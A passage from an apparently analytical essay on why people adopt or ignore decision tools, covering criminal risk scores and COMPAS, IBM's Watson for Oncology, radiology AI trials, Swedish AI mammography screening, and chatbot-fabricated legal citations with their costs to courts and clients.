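Judges had a reason for caution when they overrode the scores. If they release someone who then commits a serious crime, the public hears about it, but nobody can identify the people in jail who would have caused no trouble if released. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they could lose their jobs over such a mistake. Doctors faced a similar imbalance with the chest-pain score, because following it mostly meant admitting fewer patients. Opacity is a poor explanation for the judges' overrides, because Kentucky's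 original score was a checklist of about a dozen questions.

Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found a different pattern in Virginia (*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, 2019). Since the early 2000s, judges there had received risk scores for people convicted of crimes such as theft, fraud and drug offenses, along with a recommendation that those with the lowest risk receive an alternative to prison or jail. Judges rejected that recommendation more often than they accepted it. The scores still influenced sentences, which became longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low ones. But Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

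Virginia's judges also continued to give young defendants lighter sentences than their risk scores implied. Young people reoffend more often, so being young raised a defendant's score considerably. But judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider young people less to blame. Following the scores more closely might have prevented some crimes, but it would have meant punishing people more harshly for being young.

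These judges may have believed the prediction and still thought it the wrong basis for a sentence. In that case, more evidence of accuracy would not have changed their minds. Their behavior also may not count as disuse, because that depends on whether a better result means less crime or a fairer punishment. Stevenson and Doleac concluded that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors by assuming that judges only wanted to predict crime.

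### State v. Loomis

A Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a score that neither they nor the defendant could fully inspect. In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, after police linked the car to a shooting. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis asked for a new sentence, arguing that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company that sold COMPAS treated its method of weighing his answers as a trade secret.

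The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal in 2016, in *State v. Loomis*. It reasoned that he could check the information that went into the scores, which came from his own answers and from public records. The sentencing judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. But the court barred judges from using such scores to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required every report containing a score to warn the judge about the score's weaknesses, including that the formula was secret, that nobody had yet completed a validation study on people in Wisconsin, and that some studies had raised the question of racial bias.

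The concern about bias came partly from an investigation by the news organization ProPublica. Bench-Capon quotes its main figures from a newspaper report. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labeled 45% of black defendants as likely to reoffend, compared with 24% of white defendants. Bench-Capon argues that people can read an expert system's rules and reject any biased rules, which they could not do with COMPAS.

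The secrecy did not bring much accuracy either. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS predicted correctly in about 65% of cases. A formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did as well.

CASE never reached magistrates, although it would have shown them every rule, while Wisconsin's courts kept receiving COMPAS scores from a secret formula. Secrecy therefore did not keep COMPAS out of use, although the ruling shows only that judges were allowed to consider the scores, not how much they relied on them. COMPAS also differs from the medical tools in who chose it. A doctor who distrusted the Leeds program could ignore it, but Wisconsin's corrections department had adopted COMPAS, and Loomis, who had the strongest reason to check the formula, could not refuse to be scored by it.

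## Watson for Oncology and image-reading software

Wisconsin's courts received COMPAS scores before anyone had completed a validation study on people in the state. Hospitals in several countries tried IBM's Watson for Oncology in the 2010s on evidence that was not much better. The program, named after the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, suggested treatments for individual patients. It sorted the options into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*).

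### Watson's invented patients

IBM's engineers trained Watson for Oncology with help from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. In July 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, had presented a year earlier. According to the summary of the slides in *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review), the team had used a few hypothetical patients instead of real ones, along with treatment recommendations from a few specialists. Healthcare Dive noted that IBM had insisted the advice relied on real patient data.

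The invented patients used to train Watson had no outcomes. Specialists chose a treatment for each one, but nobody could know whether the patient would have lived longer on a different treatment. Watson could therefore learn the specialists' preferences, but not where they were mistaken. The Leeds program, by contrast, had learned from real patients.

The slides mentioned "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one, according to Gizmodo Australia, a 65-year-old man had lung cancer and severe bleeding, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. According to Fortune (2018), no patients were harmed. IBM told reporters that the account was not "an accurate or timely representation" and that the company had since trained the program on 13 cancers.

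KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* quotes STAT's report that IBM was promoting Watson around the world while its own specialists and customers were finding these errors. Hospitals thinking of buying Watson could not see this evidence about its reliability.

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62.1 million on a separate adviser based on Watson, then abandoned it. An audit found that the hospital had skirted its university's purchasing rules, as reported in The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). The project had also bypassed the hospital's normal approval process for information technology, according to Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson*. These findings concern contracts and management, so they don't show that the adviser gave bad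 advice or that doctors distrusted it, though people often cite the $62 million as proof of both.

### Agreement with doctors

Most published studies of Watson for Oncology measured concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the doctors' choice. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine such studies covering 2,463 patients. They counted a match if the doctors' choice was in either of Watson's top two categories.

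Many of the agreement rates between Watson and doctors were high. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* reports 91% agreement on 250 patients in Shanghai. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* cites breast cancer rates of 93% in India, 79% in China and 76% in Thailand. In a later Thai study, rates for past cases ranged from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer. Some of the variation came from differences in national guidelines and in what patients could afford, so a mismatch was not necessarily a medical error by Watson or the doctors.

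Even a high rate of agreement with doctors is weak evidence that a program is safe. A program that matches the doctors on 95 of 100 patients and recommends a dangerous drug for the other five scores better than one that matches them on 90 and suggests a reasonable alternative for the other ten. And a program that always agreed with its users would never improve a treatment. MYCIN's blind evaluation had been a fairer test. Edward Shortliffe, who built MYCIN, later joined IBM staff in co-writing a Thai study, *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system’s recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021).

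IBM eventually withdrew Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its health-data business. The doctors who distrusted the program had good reason to, because nobody had shown that it improved treatment. Its withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that distrust causes capable tools to go unused.

### Radiologists and a better-than-average AI

Software that reads medical images has much better evidence behind it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The AI was a neural network trained on about 224,000 X-rays, and it gave a probability for each possible finding without an explanation. The radiologists saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's prediction, the patient's clinical history, or both. Some radiologists judged the same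 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues used a panel of five experienced chest radiologists as the standard. A finding counted as present if the panel's average probability for it was above 50%. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists it was compared with. Its AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia networks, was 0.85. The best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgment scored 0.88.

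Seeing the AI's prediction moved the radiologists' answers 18% closer to it but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when they were confident that a finding was absent and reduced it when they were uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight radiologists gave to each source. In simplified form, the model that fitted best was:

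log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(AI's factor) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

The AI's factor is the number by which its prediction, taken alone, multiplies the usual odds of the finding. A source given full weight would have a weight of 1. The radiologists gave their own opinion a weight of 0.88 and the AI only 0.26, which was far too little by comparison.

They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though it came from the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding, a radiologist thinks this patient has a 60% chance of it, and the AI predicts 30%. Since 30% is well above the usual rate, a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence will become more confident. The estimate would rise to 85% with full weight on both sources, and to 67% with the weights in the formula. But the AI rated the same image as less suspicious than the radiologist did,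 so the right estimate may be below 60%.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the readings by how this second mistake would affect them, and compared the radiologists' error with and without the AI. The average error across the experiment was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expected effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
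| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

Weighted by their shares, these changes almost exactly cancel out.

General distrust of the AI doesn't explain this result well. Only 16% of the radiologists thought it inaccurate, and 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Before they started, they had read about its accuracy and seen its output for fifty example patients, but they didn't know how to combine that evidence with their own opinion of a particular patient. They received no feedback during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn how.

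In a separate experiment, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found a tendency to give AI advice too little weight. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reanalyzed the radiologists' data and, according to Agarwal and colleagues, found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more from the AI. This suggests that calibration matters in users as well as in models.

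Agarwal and colleagues concluded that a hospital should usually leave a case to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, they estimated that the most accurate division of cases would reduce the harm from errors and save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that a radiologist's reading costs. But most approved products only assist radiologists, so hospitals could not simply leave cases to the AI. The estimate also relies on the panel's opinion of which patients were ill, because nobody knew for certain.

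### Three departments in one hospital

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists' daily work in three departments of a large American teaching hospital for ten months and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had its own AI tool, and radiologists opened its result after forming their own opinion. All three tools used neural networks, had performed well in published studies and didn't explain their results. In all three departments, the AI's result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the observed cases.

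Only the lung specialists regularly changed their diagnoses because of the AI, and one called their tool "mission-critical". It circled possible nodules (small growths that may be cancer) on CT scans. When a circle surprised them, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighboring slices, changed the contrast and looked at the patient's older scans. Another doctor, puzzled by three circles, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis.

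The breast specialists each had over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes per patient. Their tool marked many spots that they considered harmless, and they usually dismissed its marks after a quick look. "It's actually just another step for me to do," one said.

Doctors in the third department estimated how mature children's bones were by comparing an X-ray of the hand with textbook pictures, one for each year of age. The AI gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, and the doctors could not relate that precision to their own method. They looked at the same X-ray and textbook again and rarely changed their minds.

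All three tools were equally opaque, so opacity alone can't explain why only one department used its tool. The lung specialists could check each answer, as DEC's staff could check a plan from XCON, by looking again at the CT scan, which contains a lot of detail a doctor may have missed. A second look at a single hand X-ray adds little. The breast specialists had more to look at but no time to do it. Lebovitz and colleagues also suggest that radiologists are more willing to investigate a tool's answers if they think it can detect things they can't.

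A leader of AI research at the hospital believed that users don't need explanations as long as a tool performs well. The bone-age tool is a partial counterexample. It matched specialists in over 95% of cases in published tests, yet the hospital's own specialists mostly disregarded its answers. But those tests measured agreement only on whether a child's development was normal. The doctors could reject the tool's exact figure and still reach the same conclusion, so they may have lost little by disregarding the tool.

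Lebovitz and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the lung specialists became more accurate, because they did not know which patients turned out to have cancer. Their observations do show that an opaque tool can change experts' minds when the experts have the time and means to check its answers.

### Explanations and wrong advice

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether this review catches mistakes. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions and chest X-rays of patients whose lungs were failing, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

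Each clinician saw some patients without AI, some with a reasonably accurate model and some with a deliberately biased one. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a colored overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

| AI advice | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
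| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models. The improvement of about two points could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to seven points. The heatmaps also added little when the model was accurate.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave anyone aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as thin bones, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

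Bad advice hurt clinicians' performance much more than good advice helped it. If these effects held in a mix of cases, a tool without heatmaps would make clinicians worse overall once more than about one in five of its answers were biased in this way. With heatmaps, the threshold would be about one in three, but that difference is as uncertain as the effect of the heatmaps.

A heatmap is also a limited explanation because it shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not how. The intelligible pneumonia models let a doctor see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and correct the error. Jabbour and colleagues' result is therefore evidence against heatmaps rather than against every form of explanation.

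*2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested an alternative to heatmaps on 69 physicians. The program found similar X-rays with the same diagnosis for the physician to compare with the patient's. Unlike heatmaps, this gives users something to check, and it seemed to help radiologists in particular.

When the AI was wrong, however, physicians did about as well with its advice as without it. They were less accurate on those cases even when they saw no AI prediction, presumably because the cases were harder. Attributing every error physicians make on such cases to the AI therefore exaggerates the harm. This more reassuring result is consistent with the findings of Jabbour and colleagues, because their biased models made mistakes that a clinician working alone had no particular reason to make.

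*Critical Engagement* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that explanations improve doctors' practice, because doctors who understand how a model reached its advice can decide whether to change their own judgment. The lung specialists made a similar decision without any explanation from the tool, while many of the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had an explanation and did not act on it. Doctors need enough information, from the model or from the patient's other scans, to test the advice.

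### Swedish mammograms

The best evidence that an opaque tool can earn trust comes from breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and these specialists are in short supply. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to normal screening or to screening with AI.

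The AI, a commercial program called Transpara, gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. According to Lund University, the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. It gave no reasons for the marks.

The trial counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. This makes it possible to estimate how many cancers the radiologists missed, without relying on other radiologists' opinions. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates of interval cancer, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts, gives the rates of detection:

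| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of screen-detected and interval cancers. With AI, it was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do.

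Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers in the AI group, 1.4 more per 1,000 women. The group had only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 (about 82 cases compared with 93), a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman. The expert panel thought the benefit was real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The trial has not yet shown whether fewer women die.

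Even so, it gave hospitals evidence that Watson's buyers never had. It tested the program in ordinary screening and counted missed cancers and false alarms, so hospitals could see that screening worked at least as well with the program as without it, even if nobody understood the network. This was practical because cancer is common enough to count. The same method can't establish trust in a flight controller that must fail less than once in a billion hours, because its failures would be too rare to count.

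The trial also required only limited trust in the opaque AI, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram and the AI was mainly used to decide which ones needed a second reader. This saved time, whereas the breast specialists Lebovitz and colleagues observed had to do extra work to consult their tool.

### Adoption since the trial

The Swedish researchers concluded that AI-supported screening "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice", The ASCO Post reports. Some clinics had started using AI before the final results came out. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its use in Germany's national program, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The European panel wrote in 2026 that the trial confirmed a role for AI in the future of screening, which implies that its use was not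 yet standard.

England was still testing the technology. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms. The system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. These figures are lower than the Swedish ones partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and so counted more later cancers. The team then ran the system at 12 sites without letting it affect any woman's care. The new mammograms differed enough from the old ones that the team had to reset the score at which the system flagged a mammogram. The Leeds program had also become less reliable when other hospitals began using it.

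Software updates raise a similar problem. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version of Transpara from the Swedish trial with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but there was almost no difference for interval cancers. A hospital using the newer version is therefore not using quite the same tool that the trial tested.

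None of these studies measures how many screening programs use AI routinely. Among radiologists in general, AI use was already common by the time of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, where about 60% of participants had worked with AI tools before. But having used a tool is weak evidence of how much a radiologist relies on it.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) directly measured how much nearly 400 radiologists relied on an FDA-approved tool for finding blood clots in the lungs as their hospital system introduced it. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year.

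Experience therefore seems to have made these radiologists rely on the tool more, although participants in the algorithm-aversion experiments had become less willing to use a model after seeing it err. The radiologists had much longer to get used to the tool and could check each finding on the scan. Their increased agreement with the AI may not be an improvement, because they could have stopped checking. Deaths among patients did not change, while each radiologist's monthly number of scans nearly doubled. Some radiologists still rejected half of the clots the AI flagged, while others accepted almost all of them.

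## Language models that are used although they fabricate

A regulator had approved the blood-clot tool that the radiologists came to rely on, and their hospital system had introduced it. Lawyers, doctors and the public started using chatbots such as ChatGPT without either step, and use kept growing after the chatbots became notorious for inventing facts. That growth is the strongest evidence against the claim that people leave capable AI unused when they can't trust it.

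A chatbot runs on a language model, which writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. If the model lacks the right fact, it may state a false one just as confidently, which researchers call hallucination. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, repeats Kalai and colleagues' argument that training and testing reward guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right court case. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing scores 0.3 points on average and admitting ignorance scores none. A model can fabricate in this way without aiming to mislead its user, so hallucination differs from deliberate deception.

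### Growing use, low trust

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, found that about half used chatbots. In August 2024, a third said they had ever used one, although Pew worded that question differently. The share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026.

The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians at about the same time for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. The table lists use alongside attitudes, and one of its figures comes from a CNN poll that Good Morning America reported in June 2026.

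| Group | Use | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| US adults | 49% use chatbots, 24% daily | 59% have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly |
| US adults (CNN) | – | 69% trust AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for users |
| US physicians | 72% use at least one AI application in their practice | 76% say AI helps them care for patients; 40% are as concerned as they are excited |

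Young adults use AI the most, yet they are more likely than older people to expect it to harm society and themselves. But the survey questions about trust are mostly about companies, and a person can distrust a company and still believe its chatbot's answers. Among chatbot users, 58% told Pew that chatbots made them better informed, and 10% said the opposite.

Among adults who don't use chatbots, 45% said distrust of the information was a major reason. That is about 23% of all adults. Distrust alone probably keeps away fewer people than that, because respondents could give several reasons, and more of them cited a lack of interest (60%) or worries about their personal data (54%).

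### Invented cases in court

Mata v. Avianca, a lawsuit against an airline in New York, was the first well-known case of a lawyer filing material that a chatbot had made up. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, lists ten fabricated cases in the lawsuit, all from ChatGPT. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court.

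The publicity did not stop other lawyers from making the same mistake. Charlotin's database listed 1,398 decisions by early May 2026. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, it had reached 2,184 by 10 October, an increase of about five a day. The United States accounted for 1,492 of that total. A separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 that month (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

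Vaquill counted the American cases that involved lawyers by year:

| Year | US cases involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026 (to October) | 361 |

These figures don't measure how often lawyers file fabrications, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI or how many fakes go unnoticed. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents checking more carefully. Charlotin includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

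In 885 of the 1,492 cases in the United States, the person who filed the material was representing themselves. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites courts' observations that such people often don't know that AI can invent cases and have no access to commercial legal databases. Their cases are therefore weak evidence that people knowingly use unreliable tools. Lawyers' cases are stronger evidence, because a lawyer in 2026 probably knows that AI can invent cases.

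Penalties vary widely. The database records a payment in 158 of the American cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204, in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky in Oregon. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. In 116 cases there was also a professional sanction. In one 2026 case, a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers from practicing before it for six months, and said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their filing.

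Judges and prosecutors have made the same mistake. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Georgia canceled a trial court's order and sent the case back. Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the users of AI in that case. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

### Testing the tools made for lawyers

Legal publishers offered tools that seemed to prevent fabrication. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database of real cases and laws, then give the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer from them. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

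Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such promises with more than 200 legal questions. They registered the questions in advance, so they could not later drop any with inconvenient results, and checked every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly stated that a source supported a point. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, less often than the general-purpose model GPT-4.

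Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, compared with 42% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Westlaw's tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other legal tools. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

Searching a database doesn't solve the problem because a document can resemble the question and still not apply to it. A decision may come from another state, or a later court may have overruled it. On a question tried out before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The decision behind the old standard is real, so a lawyer who checked only whether it existed would have missed the error.

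Magesh and colleagues designed their questions partly to expose weaknesses, so their error rates may be higher than in everyday research. They also tested products from 2024. The results of a later test, *VLAIR*, were more favorable to AI. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI gave 200 questions from law firms to three legal AI products, ChatGPT and a group of practicing lawyers, who could use any resource except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing their source. The AI products scored 74–78% overall and the lawyers 69%.

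This is good evidence that the tools were capable, though the lawyers may have scored lower because their answers were shorter. It is weaker evidence about the products most lawyers use. *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders did not take part, and Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication.

Newer models don't always fabricate less. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They looked up more than 8,000 citations and counted those that matched no real case or gave a real case the wrong name. The rate fell from about 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025.

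Even low rates add up over a whole document. If a share *p* of citations is fake and the fakes occur independently, a document with *n* citations contains at least one with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With ten citations, the figure is 12% for the GPT-4o version and 49% for GPT-5.1. Both figures exclude citations of real cases that don't support the lawyer's point. Demir cites a public tracker in which 933 of 2,203 court matters involved that kind of error.

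Demir's own experiment, from October 2026, tested whether language models choose "none of these" when every other answer is wrong. It used 5,314 passages from court opinions, each citing an earlier case, and the models had to choose from a list what that case had decided. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir had replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case. The six models tested picked a wrong answer for 38–86% of these. They had little time to reason, so they might do better in normal use.

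### What doctors use AI for

The AMA's survey covers every kind of AI, but most of the common uses involve reading or writing text:

| Use | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visits | 21% | 28% |
| Summarizing patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
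| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

The AMA said in its press release that 81% of physicians use AI. This is the survey's figure for "awareness or use", and it includes the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered.

MYCIN and the Leeds program were built for diagnosis and treatment, but only 17% of physicians use AI to help with diagnosis. Some of the others may lack a suitable tool rather than refuse to use one. Of the physicians who thought this use relevant, 45% were already using AI for it or expected to by the end of 2026.

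Doctors most often use AI to summarize research, and these summaries are hard to check without reading the research. Mistakes in a visit note are much easier to spot, because the doctor has just seen the patient. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a test of AI systems that search the web and write reports with references. The best system scored only 65% for the quality of its citations and 68% for factual accuracy. If doctors' tools are no better, many doctors are using AI where its errors are hard to see.

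### Why people didn't give up on them

Language models avoided most of the practical obstacles that had stopped earlier tools. A lawyer can open a free chatbot without asking an employer to buy anything. A consultation with MYCIN could take an hour, and the Leeds program took five minutes in addition to the time spent filling in its form. A chatbot accepts an ordinary question and answers in seconds, and nobody has to write new rules before it can handle a new subject. It also drafts letters, translates and searches for information, so a person who finds it useless for one task may keep using it for another.

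Users can also check much of the output, or benefit from it even if it is partly wrong. An editor can fix a weak draft, just as DEC's staff could correct a bad plan from XCON. No experiment separates these advantages, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Together they suggest that many explanations based on trust understate how much a tool's use depends on the time and effort it takes.

People may also keep using language models because the models' errors are hard to notice. The Pittsburgh doctors lost faith in the chest-pain score after it made a mistake that any of them could see. But a legal case invented by a language model has a plausible name, court and date, so it looks real until somebody searches for it. Users who never search have no bad experience to put them off.

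Users who check citations may soon stop. If a lawyer looks up 20 citations from the GPT-4o version that fabricated 1.23% of them, the chance that all 20 are real is 0.9877²⁰, or 78%. With GPT-3.5, which fabricated 25%, the chance would have been about 0.3%. Users of the better model are therefore more likely to decide that checking is a waste of time, though the model still invents cases.

This is over-reliance. It also made clinicians less accurate when Jabbour and colleagues gave them advice from biased models. The clinicians had to either accept the model's answer or spend time testing it, as a lawyer does with a list of citations.

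Some people who file fake citations, however, did not trust the model. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found lawyers who told courts that they did not have time to check. Such a lawyer may know the risk and take it, so a rise in fabricated citations does not show that trust is growing.

### The price of checking

An unreliable tool loses part of its value even when people use it, because somebody has to check its work. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to research and write a document, and a model can draft it in minutes with 20 citations. If each citation takes six minutes to look up and read, checking takes two hours, and the lawyer saves about half the time. If the draft has 40 citations, checking takes four hours, and the lawyer saves no time.

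Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that newer models cite more cases per document, and that the cases are more obscure. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark decisions, and the median case it cited had over 500 citations from other sources. For one version of GPT-4o, the median was 105. A lawyer may recognize a landmark case from memory but will probably have to look up an obscure one.

When the person filing a document doesn't check the model's output, the other side's lawyers and the court have to. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that in October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered an attorney to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations. *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a month earlier another judge barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents'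 costs. These awards put a price on the checking in individual cases, but they are weak evidence of the average cost because they come from disputes that went badly wrong.

Clients can suffer too. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a lawyer who presented the state's highest court with police testimony that ChatGPT had invented. The court fined the lawyer, but a client appealing a murder conviction has much more to lose.

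Software can do some of the checking, but so far it also creates work by raising false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in excerpts from real legal briefs and had an AI agent based on GPT-5 look for them. It found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score, which also penalizes false alarms, was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. A quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are presumably rarer in ordinary filings, so an even larger share of the warnings there would be false.

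A model that reliably flagged its doubtful answers would save more time, because its user could check only those. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one chose an option in 30% of the passages that had no right answer, but it also rejected every option in 26% of the passages that did have one. The six language models rejected every option in fewer than 8% of the passages that had a right answer. A lawyer using the cautious model would therefore file fewer wrong citations but make more unnecessary searches. Accepting the best language model's answer only when a decision model agreed halved its wrong citations but left more cases for a person to review.

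### Where distrust still limits use

Courts have mostly responded to fabrication by requiring a person to take responsibility, and few have banned the tools. By May 2024, more than 25 US federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues. Demir reports that California now requires its courts to adopt AI policies that address hallucination, and that the state's bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A federal appeals court considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it. Lawyers are responsible for the filings they sign, whatever tool produced them.

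These rules let lawyers use a model for research and drafting, but don't allow them to let it file a document that nobody has checked. In radiology, too, the barrier is mostly to letting a model act alone.

Where the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions, as in Amodei's example, a bank may still use a language model to summarize an applicant's documents, but not to make the decision without an explanation.

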